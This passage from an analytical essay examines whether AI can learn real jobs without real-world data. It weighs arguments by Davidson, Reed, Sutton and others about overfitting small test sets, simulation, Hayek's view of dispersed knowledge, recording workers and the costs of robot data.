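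Testing an algorithm on a few real tasks will usually reveal this kind of general flaw. If it fails at 80% of real tasks, the chance that four randomly chosen tasks all go well is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The same test is much less likely to reveal a flaw that affects only some tasks. If the algorithm fails at one task in 20, the chance that all four go well is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Davidson's small sample could therefore show that a method works outside the data centre, but not that it works nearly everywhere.

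### How a small test set wears out

In Davidson's procedure, developers use results on the few real tasks to decide what to try next. Each time they do, those tasks become a less reliable check on the learning algorithm.

Suppose a company tests learning algorithms on 20 real jobs and counts how many each one learns to the required standard. Its AI researchers propose 50 algorithms, each of which would learn 60% of all jobs. Their average score will be about 12 out of 20, but some will score higher by luck. The highest of the 50 scores will be 16.7 on average, or 83%. If the company picks the algorithm with that score and announces the result, it will overstate the algorithm's ability by an average of 23 percentage points.

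| Algorithms compared, all with a true rate of 60% | Average top score on 20 jobs | Average top score on 200 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 76% | 65% |
| 50 | 83% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 71% |

The table assumes that each algorithm's luck is independent. Algorithms that share most of their code tend to fail at the same jobs, which reduces the inflation.

Selection is still useful when the algorithms' true rates differ. If those rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 50 algorithms will, on average, score about 90% and have a true rate of about 74%. The company will have found a better learner than most, but the learner's score will be about 16 points too high.

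To measure the true rate, the company needs jobs that weren't used in the search. An algorithm with a true rate of 60% has a 1.6% chance of learning at least 17 of 20 such jobs. But if the company uses that result to improve the algorithm, it needs a new set of jobs for the next check. Ten rounds would use 200 jobs. Each job needs at least 300 tasks to support a claim of 99% reliability, so the total is at least 60,000 tasks. That is far more than a few, but an AI company could easily afford the $6 million it would cost to have an expert check each task at $100.

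AI research agents already overfit in this way. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents entered machine-learning competitions and chose their final entries by their scores on data they had used throughout the search. Choosing by hidden test scores instead would have raised the share of entries winning medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that difference is luck, because choosing the entry with the highest test score favors entries that scored well by chance.

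In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), AI models searched for ways to make programs run faster. Of 53 improvements the search accepted, 37 held up under conditions it had not used. One that failed had made its program faster on small problems but slower on large ones.

Large test sets can be reused for much longer before their results become unreliable. Researchers had reused ImageNet's 50,000 test images for years when a Berkeley team built a new test set in 2019. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models' ranking barely changed, which suggests that the new images were harder and that reuse had done little damage.

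*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) looks for the reason that repeated testing does so little harm in ordinary machine-learning research, when in theory it could do a great deal. As the title suggests, a short description leaves little room to memorise a test. A standard bound makes this precise. If b bits are enough to describe an algorithm and the test has n independent items, then with 95% confidence its score exceeds its true rate by no more than

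√((b ln 2 + 3) / 2n).

For an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 2.7 percentage points with 50,000 items. With 20 items, the bound is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

### Ranking learners without real problems

As a more basic objection, Reed asks how AI researchers in a data centre could judge which of two continual-learning algorithms (ones that keep learning on the job) is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on, like the one evolution had.

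*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against this. The researchers compared 12 algorithms that make predictions from hospital records, using two collections of records. For each collection, experts wrote ten medically useful tasks, such as predicting organ failure. The researchers also generated ten tasks at random, each to predict whether an arbitrary event would appear in a patient's record within an arbitrary period.

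Twelve algorithms make 66 pairs. In one collection, the algorithm that did better on the random tasks also did better on the expert tasks in 60 of those pairs (91%). Across all the comparisons, including those between the two collections, agreement ranged from 76% to 92%. The same algorithm always came first, and the same three always came last.

But even the random tasks were about real patients, so although the study shows that developers may not need experts to design their tests, it doesn't show that they can do without real-world data. The expert tasks also varied more, with 15% to 17% of the pairwise comparisons on individual tasks contradicting the overall order, compared with 8% to 11% on random tasks.

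Evidence from engineering supports Reed. *BOCoDe* (2026) compares methods of Bayesian optimisation, which search for a good design when each trial is expensive. For problems with a single objective and no constraints, a method's rank on synthetic problems had no statistically significant relationship with its rank on engineering problems. Rankings were moderately stable for problems with constraints or several objectives.

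*Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) tested models that choose an optimisation algorithm for each new problem. When researchers trained these models on one collection of problems and tested them on another, most did little or no better than a simple baseline. Training on all the collections together worked better.

Synthetic rankings are thus sometimes good and sometimes worthless, and developers won't know which without testing the algorithms on some real tasks. How many tasks they need depends on how much the algorithms' success rates differ. If one algorithm can learn 80% of tasks and another 60%, about 30 real tasks would be enough to rank them correctly 95% of the time. If the rates were 80% and 75%, it would take about 380.

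A few real tasks could therefore confirm a breakthrough, which is mostly what Davidson has in mind, but they could not guide a long series of small improvements. If the new learner came from such a series, developers would have to choose nearly every improvement by its results on digital tasks and hope that the rankings held on real ones.

### Whether automated researchers could find the algorithm

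All of this assumes that there is a new algorithm to test. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubts that automated AI researchers could invent one without a child's ability to learn. Reed similarly told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weaker at finding new paradigms.

An inventor doesn't need the ability it is trying to create, however. Evolution can't learn as a child does, but it produced children. AI is also already finding better algorithms:

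- In *ASI-Evolve* (2026), AI-designed RL algorithms beat GRPO by up to 12.5 points on a set of competition mathematics problems.
- In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models wrote game-playing programs that also worked on games left out of the search.
- In *AutoData* (2026), AI agents used a small model to find better ways of selecting pretraining text, and the methods still worked for models of several other sizes.

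These are improvements to familiar kinds of methods, but none comes close to the hundredfold gain in sample efficiency that AI might need to learn a job the way people do.

The comparison with evolution also raises a problem, because a search without much insight needs a huge number of trials. Gaspard estimates that DeepMind's rule for the 57 Atari games needed about 34 billion steps of play. The more automated researchers rely on trial and error, the more their results depend on having the right problems to test on, so this answer to Patel makes Reed's objection more important.

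Davidson answers that automated researchers would make up for poor learning by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people. Human researchers could keep doing the parts of the work where data is scarce. Without human help, AI would have to rely on constant checking and very long reasoning.

One reader of Davidson's newsletter agreed that learning algorithms generalise further than trained models, but doubted that this would be enough. Judgement about which research is promising goes out of date as a field advances, so an AI that learns slowly might not keep up with its own discoveries. Davidson's paradigm tax is a version of this problem, though he expects it to cause only a delay. Patel's "super implausible" seems too strong given what AI can already discover, but nobody has shown that these abilities are enough to produce a new way of learning.

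Davidson concedes that poor generalisation from RL could also delay automated researchers, because there is much less data on research judgement than on coding. If AI companies have to build data for most of a researcher's work, they will only need to cover one field instead of 900 occupations, and they already employ the experts. But the later steps in Davidson's argument can't happen until the companies have finished building that data.

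### A perfect algorithm with only today's data

In May 2026, David Rein proposed a thought experiment that skips the search by starting with a perfect training algorithm that has only the data available today. Herbie Bradley replied that this assumes a miracle.

The thought experiment helps separate what the data contains from what current methods can learn from it. Manuals, textbooks, forums and videos contain a lot of information about most jobs, and a much better algorithm might learn far more from them. It still couldn't learn facts that nobody has recorded, such as which nurses on a particular ward can cover for each other, but a new nurse doesn't know that on the first day either and finds out by asking.

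Bradley's reply is a fair objection to any forecast that relies on such an algorithm, since we can imagine one without knowing when, or whether, anyone will find it. But the reply doesn't show that today's data is inadequate. Even a perfect algorithm would still need to be tested, because a hospital couldn't know it was perfect and would have to try it on wards that weren't used to develop it.

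## Whether the missing data can be simulated

A system training in a data centre can't ask colleagues who covers for whom, as a new nurse can. Reed thinks most work depends on such information. For most tasks of interest, he writes, "the data required does not exist at all", or at least not in a form that companies can easily give their models. Developers mostly have writing about the work, so even a learner a thousand times as efficient would have no examples of the work itself.

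Data can be missing for several reasons. A bank may keep its records private, or a ward manager may know the answer but never have written it down. A developer could buy the bank's records and interview the manager, though this may be expensive. The data is impossible to collect only if nobody knows the answer yet.

Reed's arithmetic also holds only while the amount of data is zero. Davidson's learner would start each job with roughly the data a new employee sees, and from then on sample efficiency matters a great deal. Reed and Davidson disagree about whether developers can prepare a system for the job, and check that it is ready, before it starts. Simulation is the obvious way to do both.

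### Software, a board game, a negotiation and a drone

How much a simulation can supply varies a lot from one kind of work to another:

| Work | What records exist | What a developer could simulate | What only an outcome can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, its history, bug reports | Running and testing the program | Whether people want it and can maintain it |
| The card game Dominion | Rules and strategy advice | Every game, exactly | Very little |
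| A business negotiation | Final contracts, some emails and memoirs | Bargaining between AI systems | What this buyer or seller would have accepted |
| A combat drone | Component data, physics, some footage | Flight, range and cost | Whether it survives the enemy's response |

Reed accepts that even code, his main exception, is an incomplete record. He thinks this is why nobody can yet hire even an excellent coding agent outright as an engineer. In a footnote, he extends the exception to some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer.

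Reed blames Claude's poor play at Dominion on training that rewards advice that looks good rather than moves that win. He may well be right, but Dominion games are a poor example of data that developers can't simulate. A program can enforce the rules and play millions of games, as AlphaZero did with chess, so developers would need only computing time to produce the missing data.

Games that depend on alliances are harder. Reed also plays Twilight Imperium, a strategy game that takes about twelve hours, and prepares for weeks. He says his plans have almost no predictive value after the first five minutes, because the other players don't do what he expected.

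Research on Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, supports him up to a point. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained an agent to play a version without messages, using only games against itself. It learned a strategy incompatible with the play of agents trained on human games. A year later the company, by then called Meta, built Cicero, which negotiates in writing. Cicero combined self-play with records of about 40,000 online games, including the players' messages. Over 40 games against people, it scored more than twice the average of its opponents. Simulation alone had prepared an agent for the wrong opponents. Meta could correct this with records of people playing, without data on each new opponent.

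Most business negotiations leave a record of the final price in the contract, but not of the lowest price the seller would have taken. Two AI systems could bargain over the same deal a million times, but whoever built the simulation would have to make up the seller's limit.

Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He thinks AI could already speed up drone design, but he doubts that a future Claude could produce a superior drone from start to finish without advice from someone at the front or watching prototypes crash. A soldier could give much of that advice in an afternoon, but seeing crashes requires real flights, and the enemy will respond to a new drone only after seeing it.

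### Knowing whether a skill has improved

One of Reed's two reasons for doubting simulation is that an AI can't tell whether it is getting better at something if it never sees real results. He imagines Claude 8 testing whether a new algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States, using only a "Become-POTUS eval". He takes the SWE-bench maintainer study as an early sign of the same problem. He also borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which the only worthwhile restaurant benchmark is opening and running a restaurant.

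You can't learn from a simulation alone how well its scores predict real results. Suppose a company simulates 100 marketing plans and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average plan. If simulated scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real results, the winner's real results will be about 1.25 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is zero, they will be no better than average, even though the simulated score is the same.

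Real trials can test whether a simulator predicts how well marketing plans work. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with real results, about 30 trials spread across the plans would usually be enough to distinguish that correlation from zero. This supports the view that validation needs little real-world data. However, trials of marketing plans are slow, and a simulator that is right about ordinary plans may be wrong about the unusual ones that a long search finds.

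Davidson replies that checking work is easier than doing it. He adds in his Forethought essay that human experts already build RL environments that produce better data than any expert could demonstrate. Checking is plainly easier for a mathematical proof, and partly so for a contract, where a reader can spot a missing clause without being able to draft the whole document. It isn't easier for work like a restaurant menu, because the only way to check it is to try it on customers and see whether they come back.

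A checker may also miss the worker's errors because it lacks the same information. An AI without information about how warehouses handle returns could write a returns task and a grader that are fully consistent with each other but wrong about real warehouses.

### Facts that do not exist until people act

Reed calls his other reason "more fundamental and more speculative". He suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce practice data for some tasks, because that data exists only once people in a market act on their preferences. He attributes this point to Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier.

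In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. If a planner knew every resource, preference and technique, he wrote, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. But no planner can know all this, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone in a week. Statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in location or quality.

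Prices let people use this scattered knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because someone finds a new use for it or a source of supply fails. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin, most of them without knowing why.

That essay is about knowledge somebody already has, and Hayek grants that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the market. Reed needs the stronger idea that some of the facts aren't known to anyone yet, which is closer to a lecture Hayek gave in 1968. The lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), describes competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. These include which things count as goods and how scarce they are. Before a café opens, for example, a survey can't find out what its future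 customers think of the food, because they have no settled opinion yet.

Hayek noticed that we could measure how well competition discovers facts only in artificial cases where we already knew the facts, and in those cases we wouldn't need competition. A simulated market has the same problem. Developers can check it against past product launches, but they want to use it for products that nobody has sold.

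Hayek's argument supports Reed's view that some learning has to happen in the market, but it doesn't imply that the learning would take years or require data from most of the economy. Hayek was arguing against planners who wanted to replace the market, whereas an AI that ran a café would take part in it. His tin example is largely about how little each participant has to know. An AI could set a price, watch the sales and change the price, as any owner does.

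It also applies to only part of the economy. Reed himself claims it for "several tasks", far fewer than the "most tasks" he thinks lack a record. It doesn't apply to payroll, for example, because the correct payroll for March doesn't depend on what customers turn out to like.

In another footnote, Reed credits Bradley with the further point that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as companies adopt AI. If so, a simulation of last year's work would prepare a system for jobs that earlier systems had already changed, and developers would learn what the next jobs were only by deploying the system.

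### Building a simulation from partial evidence

Davidson expects AI to base its simulated jobs on real-world material, which could come from the internet, from experts paid to explain their work, and from companies that already use AI. He considers high-fidelity simulations of whole workflows more speculative than other kinds of synthetic data.

To simulate a nursing rota, a developer might start with several years of old rotas and ask a ward manager why certain nurses never work together. Logs from an AI assistant would add which of its suggestions the manager rejected. A simulation built from these sources would be much better than one built from a textbook on hospital management. It would still be weakest on arrangements that nobody has tried, because the records contain no results for them and the simulated results would be guesses.

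People also take jobs for which no data exists. The first managers of online shops had no records of earlier online shops, and many of them did well enough. But they knew a lot about customers from ordinary life, and they could try things and see what happened. Their example is good evidence that someone can learn a job without past records of it, but weak evidence that anyone could learn it in isolation. Reed would say that the example describes deployment.

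An approximate simulation might still be enough for an AI to learn how to learn. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world whose rules and goals could vary in more than 10⁴⁰ ways. When given a new task, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did, without changing its weights. The simulation only had to vary so much that memorising solutions was useless, and it didn't resemble any workplace.

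AdA's test tasks came from the same simulated world as its training, which favours good results. Gaspard's learning rule helped on games people designed, but much less than on new games from the generator it was trained on. Learning how to learn in a simulated world seems to help elsewhere, but testing only in that world overestimates how much.

### Sutton and Javed's big world

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, rejects the whole approach. In 2026 he founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. That summer they explained their view in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where Sutton called the industry's use of synthetic data "just a big mistake".

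Their argument rests on the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. They say this must be true because the world contains other agents. Two of the largest AI systems could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations and keep learning so that they suit the part of the world it is in. Sutton thinks other people's minds are especially hard to imitate. For example, he cared what his hosts thought about investing in his company, which synthetic data could not have told him.

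Javed objects that an expert must decide what data to simulate. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. A developer could simulate 50 different universes without producing the right data, unless an expert had first worked out what the drone needed to learn. The drone could instead learn from its own flights.

Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, pointed out that some newer self-driving companies trained mostly in simulation and then adjusted their systems for real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, presumably finding and fixing gaps between simulation and reality several times. He does see value in simulation, but he wants each agent to build its own simulator from experience so that it can correct the simulator when a prediction fails.

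This concession narrows the disagreement. An agent's own model of the world would be just as "microscopic", to use Sutton's word, as one that engineers wrote. The size of the world is therefore a reason to keep correcting simulators against real results, not to avoid them altogether. Automated engineers might one day do the repairs that Javed describes, which would remove the human bottleneck but not the need for real results.

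Sutton and Javed agree with Reed that AI has to learn in the real world, but they don't want to collect expert records of every job first. They think each copy of the AI would learn its own job from its own experience, which is close to Davidson's picture of a new employee.

Their method is also unfinished. If a developer updates a whole model after each new example, the model loses much of what it had learned. Sutton proposes to prevent this by giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and by continually adding new units with random weights. Javed says a developer would have to train a new model this way from the beginning. Sutton said in a July talk in Shanghai that his full design can't yet be built and that general AI might take another five, ten or twenty years (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*).

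### The case for invented worlds

The most ambitious opposing bet comes from David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, who led the work on AlphaZero. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Junhyuk Oh, the Disco RL paper's lead author, will run its reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, without pretraining.

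Silver agrees with Sutton that AI should learn from experience, but he thinks much of that experience can come from simulations. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he proposes putting agents in simulations where they would learn to achieve goals and work with one another, though he gives few details. His best evidence is a series of systems that went beyond human data, which he listed in a 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*. They include AlphaZero, the mathematics system AlphaProof, and the learning rules from DiscoRL, which are the most relevant here because they carried over to unfamiliar games. But board games and formal mathematics have exact rules that a computer can apply, unlike markets or hospital wards. Silver also says in the WIRED interview that a system unable to interact with the real world would remain "an avid flat-earther", even if it kept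 improving its own code.

The case for synthetic text is more modest but has better evidence. The Next Web's *The industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’* covers research on both sides. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers add it to their existing human data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, many of them written by GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, so a model trained on synthetic data can outperform the model that wrote much of that data.

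The Next Web points out that Sutton's objection is weakest for mathematics and code, because a computer can check the answers. Simulating people is a harder test of whether simulation can supply the missing data.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares real people with "digital twins", language models that are each given one person's answers to about 500 questions and then answer new ones as that person. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2. The twins made far fewer mistakes than the people did when asked to define various consumer fees. On whether fees were fair, the twins' average answer was close to the human average, but their answers varied less than people's do. Their answers to political questions were also too consistent. More detail about each person may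 not solve this, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that richer personas "fail to deliver individual fidelity".

Simulated answers save very little real data if their correlation with real answers is 0.2. In prediction-powered inference, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, a researcher simulates many answers and uses a smaller number of real ones to correct the average. If simulated answers cost almost nothing and their correlation with real answers is r, the number of real answers needed falls to about 1 − r² of the original number. A survey of 1,000 people would still need about 960 real answers at a correlation of 0.2, and about 190 at 0.9.

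Simulations do much better on group averages for familiar products. Maier and colleagues (2025) used language models to imitate 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had said how likely they were to buy various personal care products. The simulated panels agreed with the real ones about 90% as well as two panels of real people would be expected to agree with each other. That could save manufacturers a good deal of research, though the surveys didn't measure whether people actually bought the products.

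Predicting an individual's exact actions is far harder. Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the start of real online shopping sessions, drawn from a set of almost 32,000, and had them predict the shopper's next action. Without further training, the models were right about 12% of the time. A small model trained on records of real shoppers was right 17% of the time.

Online shops mostly care about averages, which they measure with A/B tests. A shop shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares the results, typically over several weeks. In February, *SimGym* (2026) concluded that AI shoppers can "reliably predict A/B test outcomes". A second paper from May, also called *SimGym* (2026), tested the same system on 50 shops in 16 countries. It checked whether the AI shoppers correctly predicted if a redesign would make customers add more or fewer items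 to their baskets, and how well the predicted changes correlated with the real ones.

Fifty shops are enough to show that such a system beats guessing, since someone tossing a coin would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time. But the measure of its accuracy would be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way for a score of 75%.

These simulations also depend on real records. SimGym builds its shoppers from the traffic of actual shops. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026) bases its simulated customers on real behaviour and tests them against 40 past experiments on clicks and subscriptions. It presents the simulation as a complement to live experiments. A company with years of customer data could use such tools to decide which designs to try, but one entering a new market would have much less data to build them from.

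In 2025 the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran both a simulated shop and a real one. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, had built a simulated vending-machine business in which a formula set how much customers bought at each price. Starting with $500, the model finished with about $1,570 on average, compared with $844 for a human tester. Anthropic and Andon Labs then had the model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts. After one of them asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

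The simulated customers could only buy or not buy, so the simulation had never tested whether the model could say no to a person. The real test involved only one shop, and some of the staff enjoyed trying to trick it. Later that year, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and it mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic needed real customers to find the main faults, but not records from thousands of shops.

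## Recorded workers and robots as sources of real-world data

Anthropic got real-world data on running a shop by opening one. For most jobs, Davidson suggests recording people who already do the work, which is less disruptive. Others hope that robots will gather much of the missing data.

People who are hopeful about robots often combine two claims. The first is that robots would make real-world data plentiful, because a working robot records physical action all day. This would require companies to put many robots in many kinds of workplace and send the records back to developers. The second is that robots would reduce how much real-world data AI needs. That depends on the learning algorithm, not on the number of robots. If each of a million robots needed 10,000 demonstrations of every task, they would produce plenty of data without reducing the amount needed. A robot that learned to pack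 boxes by watching a packer for a morning would greatly reduce that amount, even though it would produce very little data itself.

### Three hundred years of experience per job

In his Forethought essay, Davidson suggests that if the whole world cooperated to collect data quickly, recording 1,000 people with head cameras for four months could give 300 years of experience per job. He rounds this down from 4,000 months, or about 333 years. These are working years, so at 2,000 hours each they come to about 670,000 hours.

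Doing the same for 900 occupations would take 900,000 people, or about 0.6% of American employees. They would record 300,000 working years, or 600 million hours, which is eleven times the practice in Mechanize's estimate for RL. Giving each person a $300 camera would cost $270 million, and paying a bonus of $10 an hour would cost $6 billion. OpenAI plans to spend about ten times that on training models next year. But a few occupations are too small to supply 1,000 people. The United States has only a few hundred wood patternmakers, for example.

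A learner as efficient as a person would need only a tiny part of the 333 years. If a new employee takes a year to become competent, a learner that needs a hundred times as much experience would take 100 years, which is still well within the total. This assumes that watching a job teaches as much as doing it. Watching usually teaches less, so the actual margin is smaller.

Recording many people at once captures rare events. Something that happens to a worker once in ten years would happen about 33 times among 1,000 workers in four months. But no recording would cover a new hire's whole first year, and recordings made from May to August would miss most companies' year-end accounts.

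Davidson's one-year forecast for competitive industries starts when the software intelligence explosion ends, by which time AI would have found a much better learning algorithm. The year ends when AI has learned the work, and employers could take longer than that to hand it over.

### Why the first recordings might fail

Reed gave Transformer an example that involves even more data per company, in which every TSMC employee is recorded and also answers the AI's questions. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, so four months of recording would yield nearly 27,000 working years. Reed still thinks the failed first round, and the time developers would need to learn to use such data, could help slow an AI takeoff by several years. His objection must be that the recordings would be hard to use, since the amount of data is clearly not the problem.

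A recording shows only what an expert did in the situations the expert encountered. With present methods, a model that imitates the expert will make a small mistake, reach a situation that appears in no recording, and then make more mistakes. Suppose the model errs on a fraction ε of steps in familiar situations and the task has T steps. In the worst case, the expected number of errors grows with εT², because one early error can lead to errors at every later step. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if no error led to others.

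Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The learner acts, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on the corrections. According to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robot developers still rely on this method. The TSMC employees who answer the AI's questions would serve as the experts, but only once the AI had begun to try the work.

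Recordings also leave out people's reasons for what they do. Vedder notes that nothing forces a model trained purely by imitation to learn what causes what. If a warehouse worker sets a box aside because of a phone call that morning, a model may learn to link the decision to the colour of the label instead. Narration would help, though people often leave out what seems obvious to them.

Davidson replies that his plan doesn't rely on current methods. People learn from messy experience, and he expects the new algorithm to do the same. McIntyre of Trajectory Labs accepts that the limitation could eventually disappear. Davidson's reply is a fair answer to the claim in Transformer's article that recordings are too unstructured for current methods, but it depends on the assumption that the algorithm exists.

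Davidson's and Reed's timetables differ less than they seem to. If one round of recording, training and testing takes six months, Davidson's year has room for two rounds, and a three-year delay would mean six. Davidson could be right even if the first round failed. Reed is also talking about an earlier stage, since he thinks AI needs such data to master AI research and chipmaking, before it has a better algorithm to help it.

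Developers could also use the recordings for validation, by showing the AI the first half of a recorded case and comparing its next steps with the worker's. A high rate of agreement would be some evidence of competence. A low rate would be hard to interpret without an expert, because two bookkeepers can handle the same invoice in different, equally good ways, and the recording shows the result of only one.

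### Whether firms would share their data

Many firms rely on private data to keep competitors out. If they gave it to an AI company, their rivals could soon buy an AI with the same knowledge. Firms normally refuse to share this data today, and Davidson notes that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Davidson's first answer is that AI companies could pay firms enough to change their minds. Suppose a property valuation firm expects future profits worth $50 million. If its records would let AI earn an extra $500 million across the industry, an AI company could offer $100 million, perhaps partly in its own shares, and both would gain. Davidson admits that some chief executives would rather run their own business, and that others would hold out for more. Holding out could be a serious problem where AI needs records from many firms, because each might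 believe its own records were the last ones needed.

He finds a second answer more convincing. An AI company could train a separate copy of its model on one firm's data, under an agreement that the copy works only for that firm. The firm would keep its advantage, but learning would be slower because nobody would pool the data.

The size of the slowdown depends on the learning algorithm. A firm with 20 accountants could record less than seven years of work in four months. That is plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but one that needed a hundred years of experience would require five years of recording or data from other firms. Exclusive agreements therefore solve the problem only if Davidson is also right about sample efficiency.

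These agreements could still fail. Davidson notes that firms may not trust the AI company, employees may resist training their replacements, the law may limit the use of customers' data, and the process may simply be slow. He thinks competition would overcome most of these obstacles, since once one company in an industry had adopted AI, the others would find it hard not to. This is plausible for haulage or customer support, but less so for public schools, courts and many hospitals, which seldom lose business to a faster rival. Governments alone employ about 15% of American workers.

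AI companies can also get demonstrations of work without involving employers, by hiring their former employees. Davidson mentions reports that OpenAI's "Project Mercury" paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Former employees can't legally take the bank's files with them, so this method teaches an AI the skills common to a profession but not what makes one firm different.

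### How robots learn and what an hour of data costs

Recording a physical job is not enough to make a robot do it, because a robot's body differs from the worker's. Developers have four main ways to get data for robots.

In teleoperation, a person remotely controls a robot's arms while the robot records its camera images and exact movements. A model then learns to produce the movements from the images. The records match the robot perfectly, but Nvidia robotics researcher Jang (2026) points out in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* that the number of robots a developer has limits how fast it can collect data. The records also cover only the situations that somebody chose to demonstrate.

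Video of people at work is far more varied, and Jang considers it the only source that can grow large enough. He hopes for 100 million hours, one sixth of what Davidson's 900,000 volunteers would record. Video doesn't capture force or touch. Robots also sometimes have to do a job differently from people. A person picks up a credit card by sliding a fingertip under it, but a simple two-fingered gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and grip it from the side, which hardly any video of people would show.

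Simulation is fast and cheap. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by running thousands of copies on one graphics chip, and the skill carried over to the real machine. Cloth, liquids and fingers that slip are much harder to simulate than legs. Ai2, a non-profit institute, released free simulators and models in March 2026 and hopes that robots will be trained mainly in simulation. Vedder expects the best method to combine simulation with real-world work by building simulations from real scenes, running RL in them, and then returning to the real robot.

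A robot can also learn from its own trials, which expose the failures that matter for that machine. But somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, and the robot must succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can help.

Few companies publish their costs, so the figures below are rough estimates. They assume that a robot costs $30,000 and lasts 6,000 hours, which works out to $5 an hour, and that staff cost $30 an hour. In 2024 Tesla advertised pay of $25.25 to $48 an hour for people to perform movements in motion-capture suits.

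| Source | Main gap | Rough cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | Situations nobody demonstrated | $35 |
| Video of people | Force, touch and the robot's own movements | Under $1 for the camera if the person is working anyway, $30 if not |
| Simulation | Physics that the simulator gets wrong | Under 1 cent, plus the cost of building it |
| The robot's own trials | Tasks the robot can't yet do at all | $10, if one person looks after six robots |

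The simulation figure assumes that a chip rented for $3 an hour runs 1,000 simulated robots at normal speed. Hours from different sources aren't equally useful, so the cheapest source in the table may not be the cheapest way to learn a job. But the cost differences are large enough to explain why developers want video. Replacing Davidson's head cameras with remotely operated robots would take 900,000 robots, which would cost $27 billion before wages.

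### What more homes and objects are worth

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much variety a robot needs in its training data. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations, using handheld grippers instead of robots, and tested the trained policies in over 15,000 robot trials. Success in new places with new objects rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping, much as He and colleagues later found for extra attempts at familiar coding and mathematics tasks.

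Lin and colleagues recommended collecting 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 places, with a different object in each place. Four people could collect that much data in an afternoon, and it was enough for about 90% success on two tasks in places the robot had never seen. But each model learned only one short task, such as pouring water.

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on tasks closer to a job, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company had collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, or about four hours per home. Performance improved as the number of training homes grew, and at around 100 it came close to that of a model trained on data from the test home.

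Those 400 hours made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web, and removing the data from other robots made the model much worse. The robot therefore needed little data of exactly the right kind, but only when it also learned from a lot of data of other kinds.

Collecting 400 hours of data across 100 workplaces for each of 900 occupations would take 360,000 hours and cost about $13 million at $35 an hour. This estimate is surely too low, because it assumes that every occupation needs only as much data as tidying a house. Most jobs involve more skills than tidying, and π0.5 still made plenty of mistakes.

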